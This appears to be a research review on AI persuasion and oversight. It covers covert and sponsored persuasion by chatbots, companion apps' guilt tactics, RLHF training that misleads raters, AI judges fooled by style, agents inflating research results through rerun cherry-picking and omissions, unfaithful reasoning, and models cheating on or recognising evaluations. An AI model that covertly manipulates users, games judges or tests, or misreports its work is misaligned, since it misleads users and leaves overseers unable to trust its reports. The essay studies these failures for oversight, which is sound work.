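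In most persuasion experiments, participants discuss an assigned topic with a model that argues openly. A company might prefer to influence its users quietly, during conversations about other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave one group's chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted naturally.

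Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point when the researchers treated the question as a yes-or-no vote. That shift could be due to chance. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation shifted support by 21 points. On a fuller attitude scale, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the open one.

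The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to encourage the topic. Forty percent of users never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. That fits the finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims.

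The comparison favours open persuasion in one respect, because Velez and colleagues measured the open effect immediately after the conversation, while a covert remark might have been weeks old when its effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times the overall figure, though still less than a third of the open effect. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted. The decay in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggests much of it would have faded.

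Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the unmodified one to call the service biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it about as much. Since a hidden agenda makes a service less trustworthy, this is a small trust gap, although the chatbot made so few covert remarks that users had little to react to. In the open conversation, people were far more likely to recognise that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, but they still changed their minds.

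Covert persuasion works much better when users ask for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
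| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Only 14.6% of people who used the last chatbot reported any bias. Every participant had come for a recommendation, so the chatbot never had to wait for a chance to make one. They also probably had weaker opinions about unfamiliar books than voters have about economic policy. The chatbot is a real version of Manzini and colleagues' hypothetical holiday assistant, which steered users towards hotels that paid.

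This is fairly direct evidence of misplaced reliance. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was no more likely to suit the reader, yet people followed the chatbot's advice as though it were acting in their interest. But the harm was slight. Participants were about as likely to keep their book instead of taking $1 whichever system they had used, and the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored.

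The labels made no clear difference to what people chose. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion in an experiment using Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt. Disclosure may help more when people are defending an opinion than when they want help with a choice.

### Persuasion by ordinary chatbots

Researchers instructed the models in these experiments to persuade. Whether chatbots do so without being told to is a separate question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* distinguishes a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques) from its efficacy (how much it changes what people believe or do). Most of the evidence above concerns efficacy.

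Estimates of how often AI systems try to persuade people in ordinary conversations depend heavily on how persuasion is defined. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice. Nearly every model reply (7,654 of 7,657) contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. But the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which is hard to avoid when giving useful advice. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

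*Emergent Persuasion (2025)* defined persuasion more narrowly, as an attempt to make a user adopt a particular belief. The researchers steered a small Qwen model towards a sycophantic or an "evil" character, which barely changed how often its replies contained such attempts. On plainly harmful topics, none did. One small model's first replies are limited evidence about commercial systems, but they give no sign that flattery and persuasion increase together.

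The clearest evidence from real products comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions (2025)* examined 1,200 real farewells on the most-downloaded apps. In 37% of them, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user would miss something. These messages sound affectionate but serve the company's interest in keeping people on the app, and the study's experiments showed that such tactics can prolong conversations.

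One well-known example of political persuasion by a deployed chatbot came in May 2025, when xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once, as Velez and colleagues would expect when a chatbot raises politics uninvited. Opportunities for subtler influence seem scarce. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. Claude has so many users that even these shares could amount to a large number of people.

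Ordinary training on users' preferences may not push chatbots to argue openly. Velez and colleagues used a public reward model, a type of model trained to predict such preferences, to score covertly and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the covert ones scored higher. A developer can also make a model more persuasive without meaning to. When instructed to persuade, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, was more persuasive and less accurate than the August 2024 version. OpenAI has not said which change in training was responsible.

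## A disputed experiment on misled human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing even when nobody has told the model to persuade. In their experiment, human raters approved more of the models' answers after RLHF and accepted far more of the wrong ones, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

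The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A year later, the conference's blog track published a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They trace much of the result to faults in the training code. They do not dispute that the raters made mistakes, but they doubt that ordinary training would have produced models that caused so many.

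### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, or ways to score an answer. The true reward is whether the answer is correct. The human reward is whether a rater thinks it is correct. The training reward is the score the model receives during RLHF, usually from a reward model that imitates raters. Developers want the true reward but rarely have enough expert time to measure it, and even ordinary raters are too slow to score every answer a model writes during training.

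A reward model learns hurried raters' preference for assertive, flattering or long answers and adds mistakes of its own, so training can favour wrong answers that score well. People will notice the problem if they don't share the reward model's weaknesses. For example, an automatic measure gave high scores to an early summarisation model's summaries that people could barely read. If people do share those weaknesses, the human reward will rise along with the training reward while the true reward stays the same.

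Training fooled human raters in this way as early as 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot hand learning to grasp objects. The raters saw the hand from only one angle, and it learned to move between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual depth cues.

### The reading and programming tasks

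On the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test for which people with no time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model. One version used a task-specific reward model, which imitated human judgments of such arguments. The other used a general reward model, which was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

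On the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

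The reading raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming raters were 10 students who knew Python. Both groups had passed a trial round and earned more for correct verdicts. The reading raters had the passage on screen but only three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so these raters had to skim. The programming raters had 10 minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

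### More approval for wrong answers

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

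The first two rows also show where the extra approval went. Approvals consist of right and wrong answers accepted, while errors consist of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. If the number of right answers stays the same,

change in wrong answers accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

By this calculation, raters accepted about 14 more wrong programming answers per 100 answers, which accounts for all the extra approval. For reading with the general reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100, which accounts for nearly all the extra approval. For reading with the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones.

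Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible raters. Raters also spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests for those answers.

In a control, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and the false acceptance rate increased much less. On the reading task, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, and raters tended to say they were unsure. The flawed reward, rather than the training method itself, therefore seems to have caused the rise in false acceptance.

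### How the wrong answers convinced people

One reading question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The starting model defended the wrong option in general terms, while the trained model defended it with invented quotations full of figures about the British and Australian economies. A rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

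The starting model also invented evidence, but raters found that evidence less convincing, partly because some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical errors were subtler. Some of these arguments quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a rater who looked up the quotation would have found it.

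Raters usually wrote three to five tests. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all of them, while the starting model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters had trouble finding the fault by reading the code and relied on their tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

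Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's activations. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. This kind of detector did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. A detector that catches deception trained into a model on purpose may therefore miss errors that arise as a side effect of training.

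### The missing story

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study. They reran the training on the reading task with the general reward and, as in the study, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models each chose a single letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model published with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

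The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and estimated that about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could score an argument on whether it sounded right but could not check whether its quotations were real or its answer was correct. Since the model being trained also seldom had the facts, it could learn little from this training except how to argue.

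The critics write that the paper never mentions these limits. A table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it. Readers could therefore hardly have known from the table that the reward models did not receive the story.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

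### Training with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

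Several things had changed at once, so they ran another version that kept the new model and instructions but again left out the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests the story accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The slight fall in the original experiment must have depended partly on the older model or its instructions, so the effect is more fragile than it first seemed.

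The critics did not repeat the human study. Their results show that the corrected training made the model more accurate, but not whether its remaining errors were easy to spot. If the corrected training had raised the false acceptance rate as much as the original did, from 46.7% to 70.2%, then out of 100 answers, raters would have accepted about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones after it. They would have accepted fewer errors, but the remaining errors would have been harder to catch.

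The critics also did not test the task-specific reward, though that reward model was missing the same information. They explain that they had little computing power, and each run with full stories took eight processors about three days.

### Wen and colleagues' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models were flawed by design, to simulate flawed supervision. They described their work as a "model organism", meaning a model built to study a particular failing. They had not instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters cannot check a long article in a few minutes. They defended the shortened passages by saying that truncation is common in training software and that many companies, unlike the leading developers, cannot afford to train on long texts.

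Nobody trained these models to deceive, and a flawed reward is not the same as an instruction to mislead. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation in the story, while a reward model that isn't given the story cannot. In *ContextRL* (2026), reward models caught more of the convincing wrong answers when they received more reference material.

Wen and colleagues also cited earlier oversight studies in which the judges could not read the full text but often had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second AI that argued the opposite side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in such studies were less accurate when they heard a single adviser, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time, than when they heard a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do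 Not*, found something similar with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. After people questioned one adviser, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change that could be due to chance. After they read a debate, it rose from 41% to 58%.

The reply also changes what the study claims to show. The original paper said that the effect arises from "standard, innocuous practices", and some later work took it that way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, called it a "real-world demonstration". A model organism can show that an effect is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common the effect is.

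### What survives the critique

The raters' errors are real, regardless of what produced the answers. Fairly skilled people who were paid to be accurate accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers on the reading task and nearly half of their faulty programs. The critique applies less to the programming result, because the model was given most problems in full and the researchers openly described the reward as a test of only two easy cases. But that result comes from only 10 raters, and the statistical evidence that their error rates rose is borderline.

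The underlying argument, that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, also holds. Chandna and colleagues accept it and agree that this has happened in deployed systems, as the GPT-4o update showed, though that update used feedback from users rather than hired raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common on a test about marketplace products. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the argument to research written by AI, where the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

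The study cannot show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect is when the reward model has access to the relevant material. The most direct test would be to repeat the human study with models trained on full stories.

### Later experiments with AI judges

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to score answers during training. Several recent experiments test this practice on math problems, which avoid the missing-story problem because the question contains everything needed to check the answer. The researchers had the correct answers but did not show them to the judges.

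In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had models judge their own answers to school math problems and trained them on the verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models against separate judges of different sizes. The table shows some of their results before and after training.

| Experiment | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
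|---|---|---|
| Zhou, model judging itself | 72% → 94% | 21% → 20% |
| Wang, smaller model with a medium-sized judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Wang, smaller model with a larger judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Wang, larger model with a larger judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The errors that judges accepted were often ordinary. In one of Wang's examples, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model derived these numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. Within a family of models, larger judges were harder to fool.

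Wang and Zhou also ran controls that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by about three points in Zhou's control, and the judge's acceptance did not become inflated. In Wang's control, the larger model gained about five points, but the smaller one showed no clear improvement. The smaller model's accuracy may therefore have stayed flat under the judges because the training was short, rather than because the judges made mistakes.

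The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. When the model could reason, it got 76% to 88% of answers right before training, and the gap afterwards was only about 9 to 13 points. Models that are usually right leave less room for such a gap, though they may also be given harder questions.

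*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with considerably stronger models. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The reward kept rising even after accuracy peaked at 72.6% and began to decline. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and not known when to stop training.

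But this does not happen with every AI judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge that stated how likely each answer was to be right never gave a small Qwen model an average reward above the model's true accuracy during 100 training steps. The ordinary judge used for comparison also scored the answers too low. All these experiments measure the training reward, so they show that optimisation can fool a judge that has the full question, but not that people would make the same mistakes.

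### Style bias in automated judges

AI judges share some of the preferences that make people poor judges of text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists several, including preferences for longer answers, attractive formatting, confident wording, citations and agreement with the user, whether or not the answer is right. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) measures such preferences by adding fabricated citations, assertive phrasing or professional formatting to wrong answers, and leaving the correct answers plain or making them hesitant. A judge that chooses the wrong answer is probably responding to the answer's style.

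*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models and found that style affected their choices much more than the order of the answers did. The bias scores were 0.10 to 0.76 for style and at most 0.04 for order. Three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred concise ones and GPT-4o was roughly neutral, so a developer cannot correct for length in the same way with every judge.

People cannot be relied on to catch these biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges. If a company uses an AI judge to select answers and then asks people to confirm its choices, those people may agree because the same features influenced them.

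Giving the judge access to evidence does not fully solve the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges could inspect the results of an AI agent's work. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but it still gave the agent a failing grade after reading a false note from a supposed expert.

Some newer AI judges are stricter. In a check of 185 claims for *EJAI* (2026), a tool for discussing the environmental effects of data centres, GPT-6 Astra marked 13.5% of the claims as unsupported, while GPT-4o marked 3.8%. Among the human raters' labels, 9.5% were "unsupported". GPT-6 Astra was not necessarily more accurate, since GPT-4o agreed with the human raters slightly more often.

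Training with a lenient judge can also stop models from admitting ignorance. The default judge in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) accepted 70% to 80% of the answers that models gave before training, many of them wrong. Models trained with it learned to answer every question, even though they could have said "I don't know".

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained against AI judges can also learn to deceive judges they never trained with. Adding more judges is therefore weaker protection than it seems. In Zhou's experiment, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

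### Making judges harder to fool

Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the model's helped most in Zhou's experiment. A judge told only to rework the problem accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while one that committed first accepted 1.2%. Human reviewers could do the same by answering a question before they read the AI's argument. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, and developers most need help with problems their judges cannot solve.

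Debate is meant for those harder problems. Kenton and colleagues added a critic, which earned reward by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy no longer fell with further training. Rewarding correct answers directly gave a peak of 77.3%. The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it won nearly every time by writing longer criticisms, which the judge favoured, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer.

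Whether debate helps also depends on who is judging. It helped human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

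## What models report about their own work and reasoning

An AI judge scoring a math solution can see the whole solution. But when an AI agent has worked on a research problem for days, its overseer rarely has time to read everything it did, and increasingly judges the work by the summary the agent writes at the end. Much of the evidence about the agent then comes from the agent itself.

### Epoch AI's test of AI researchers

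*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents can discover a new way to train models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, to develop a method that beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently done this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, so Epoch AI could measure each agent's gain as a share of SDPO's.

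| | What the agent's write-up conveyed | What Epoch AI found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's score | An improvement, with no mention of repeated runs | At most 35% of SDPO's gain, and 15% after excluding out-of-scope gains and allowing for slower training |
| Claude Fable 5's score | An improvement, with repeated runs mentioned in passing and only for some metrics | No real improvement |
| Novelty, both agents | A detailed new mechanism and hardly any earlier work | Mechanisms that did little, or that came from earlier work |

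Epoch AI's longer report of the same name (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5's gain at 2% of SDPO's, which is almost nothing.

When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs. Chance affects each run's score, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method is useless. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will average about 51.2, the best of ten about 51.5 and the best of 20 about 51.9. A reader who sees only the best score will think the method works, but new runs would still average 50.

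Owen and Bye's team discovered the difference because it had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and checked the results against them. In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of a model in training.

A fact-checker with only the write-ups would have found much less. According to Owen and Bye, the descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue, but they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. When GPT-4o had to stick to accurate claims, it promoted conspiracy theories in much the same way.

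The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several poor results. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

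This is one task with a handful of models, so it cannot show how often agents inflate their results. But Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

### Two papers that their judges rejected

An agent can also report its work honestly and still misjudge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time.

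The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers criticised poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow and nearly unreadable prose. The agent in the tabular study also overstated a negative result. It tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

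Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresented experiments and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as deceiving the reviewer into giving an unsupported result a high score. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five. Before the experiment, seven of 11 colleagues had expected the agents to cherry-pick results, and four had expected them to misreport an experiment's success.

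The agents overrated their papers. Their reviewing subagent mostly returned "Weak Reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and cited its favourable verdict on early drafts in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that this reviewer cannot be trusted on its own, and found further failures when reviewers could examine the materials behind a paper.

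When the automated reviews found serious faults, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The caveats made the papers more accurate but harder to judge. One reviewer found the writing so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that left its reruns out of its report to Epoch AI. This time the model registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a method that would beat a baseline on fixed metrics, where lucky runs could improve the results, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a good paper. One run of each kind is too few to be sure, but the difference is evidence against treating honesty in reports as a fixed property of a model.

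The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Either might partly explain the low scores. Bias is a less plausible explanation for the finding that the agents did not hide their failures, since a sceptical team would have had little reason to overlook dishonesty.

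### Error, habit and deception

Owen and Bye leave open how much of the inflation in results comes from intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The answer affects what a developer should do, because better tools for checking results would reduce errors caused by confusion but would not stop intentional cheating.

In an error, the model misunderstands its own results and repeats the misunderstanding in its report. Habitual overstatement is a style learned in training, perhaps from research papers that play up their novelty or from raters who preferred confident summaries, and it serves no aim of the model's own. In intentional deception, the model has the correct facts but misstates or omits them to make the reader believe something false. The table shows what an overseer could expect to see in each case.

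| Evidence | Error | Habitual overstatement | Intentional deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's notes and reasoning | Contain the same mistake | Contain the correct facts but no plan to hide them | Contain the correct facts, and perhaps a reason to hide them |
| Direction of the mistakes | Favourable and unfavourable | Mostly favourable | Whichever way serves the aim |
| Reply to a direct question about the omission | Repeats the mistake | Usually gives the facts | Often maintains the false account |
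| Effect of saying that someone will check | Small | Small | Fewer false claims where a check would expose them |

None of this evidence is decisive alone. A careless model may work more carefully when it expects a check, which would look like deception in the last row. A model's reasoning may also omit one of the model's motives. An overseer would need many reports on the same tasks, with different chances of being checked, before drawing a conclusion about a model.

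Both models recognised what they were doing, so on this evidence the reruns were not simple errors. It is less clear whether the models oversold the novelty of their ideas by mistake. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work in a biology exercise run by Anthropic. A model that judges novelty poorly will oversell its ideas without meaning to. But Owen and Bye found that the models' reasoning sometimes showed which earlier work the models had drawn on, so poor judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Either habit or deception could explain those cases, and Epoch AI did not run the experiments that could distinguish between them.

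Even an experienced reader can believe a model's false explanation over a correct warning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes tests of whether Claude Fable 5.2 would take forbidden shortcuts. The automatic graders marked some solutions as cheating, but peralice skimmed the model's explanations and thought the graders had bugs. A comparison with the code showed that the numbers the model gave for its solutions differed from the real ones, slightly but enough to matter. peralice calls this lying, and it may be, but the comparison shows only that the statements were false.

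### Whether stated reasoning names the real cause

Epoch AI could expose the reruns because the models had written down what they were doing. Overseers would like to use a reasoning model's written steps, its chain of thought, as a record of how it reached its answer. To test whether that record is reliable, researchers introduce an influence they control and check whether the model mentions it.

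Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If a model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then measured how often the reasoning acknowledged this:

faithfulness = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

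Models sometimes change answers at random, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint on nine of those, or 30%. It also switches to one of the two remaining options on six questions, an average of three per option. About three of the 30 switches to the hinted answer were therefore probably random. Excluding those three, the corrected rate is 9 out of 27, or 33%.

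Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had prompted its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In most cases, the reasoning contained an argument for the answer but didn't mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) later ran similar tests on reasoning models from several families and found unfaithful reasoning in all of them, but at very different rates. In every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that exerted social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. This makes sycophancy harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning, since a user's opinion is the kind of influence that models tend to leave out.

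*Lie to Me* also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. The paper describes this as suppression. A less sinister explanation is that an answer is a summary, and a model that leaves out most of its reasoning will usually leave out the hint too. Either way, a user who sees only the answer knows less about what influenced it than an overseer who can read the reasoning.

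An admission in a model's reasoning is much better evidence than silence. Suppose a hint determines 40 of a model's 100 answers, and the model acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40 and in none of the other 60. Every acknowledgement is correct, but the hint also determined 30 of the 90 answers with no acknowledgement. Silence therefore lowers the probability that the hint determined an answer only from 40% to 33%.

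Hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful for monitoring than it is on long tasks. A model can pick a quiz answer without writing anything about the hint, but an agent would find it hard to plan and compare dozens of training runs without writing about them. The Epoch AI transcripts are consistent with this. However, reasoning may not stay this useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a single model released with two levels of safeguards, ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

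### What a score proves when a model recognises the test

Overseers can score a model on tasks instead of relying on its account of itself. But the score reflects ordinary use only if the test measures what its designers intended and the model behaves the same way outside it. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and be hard to game, and that this is particularly difficult with agents, which can run code and use the internet.

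METR (2026), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy, and in one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR warns that its measurement of the model's ability depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.)

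How evaluators count cheating can change a model's score considerably. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those 60, evaluators could report a success rate of 60% by counting the 20 as passes, 40% by counting them as failures, or 50% by leaving them out. None of these figures shows how many of the 20 tasks the model could have solved without cheating.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic measures this in its automated audits, in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in each transcript and an AI judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the shares from the Mythos 5.2 system card of November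 2026:

| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more for test recognition |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures do not show that the audits are 43% wrong, or that the model behaved better in those transcripts. cheema objects that the card's wording leaves unclear how often the model recognized tests, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Recognizing a test might make a model behave better because it is being watched, or worse because nothing real is at stake. Without an estimate, readers of the card cannot tell how much to adjust the other results.

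peralice tried to measure the effect in a single test environment that tempts models to take a shortcut. In one condition, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, told that it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

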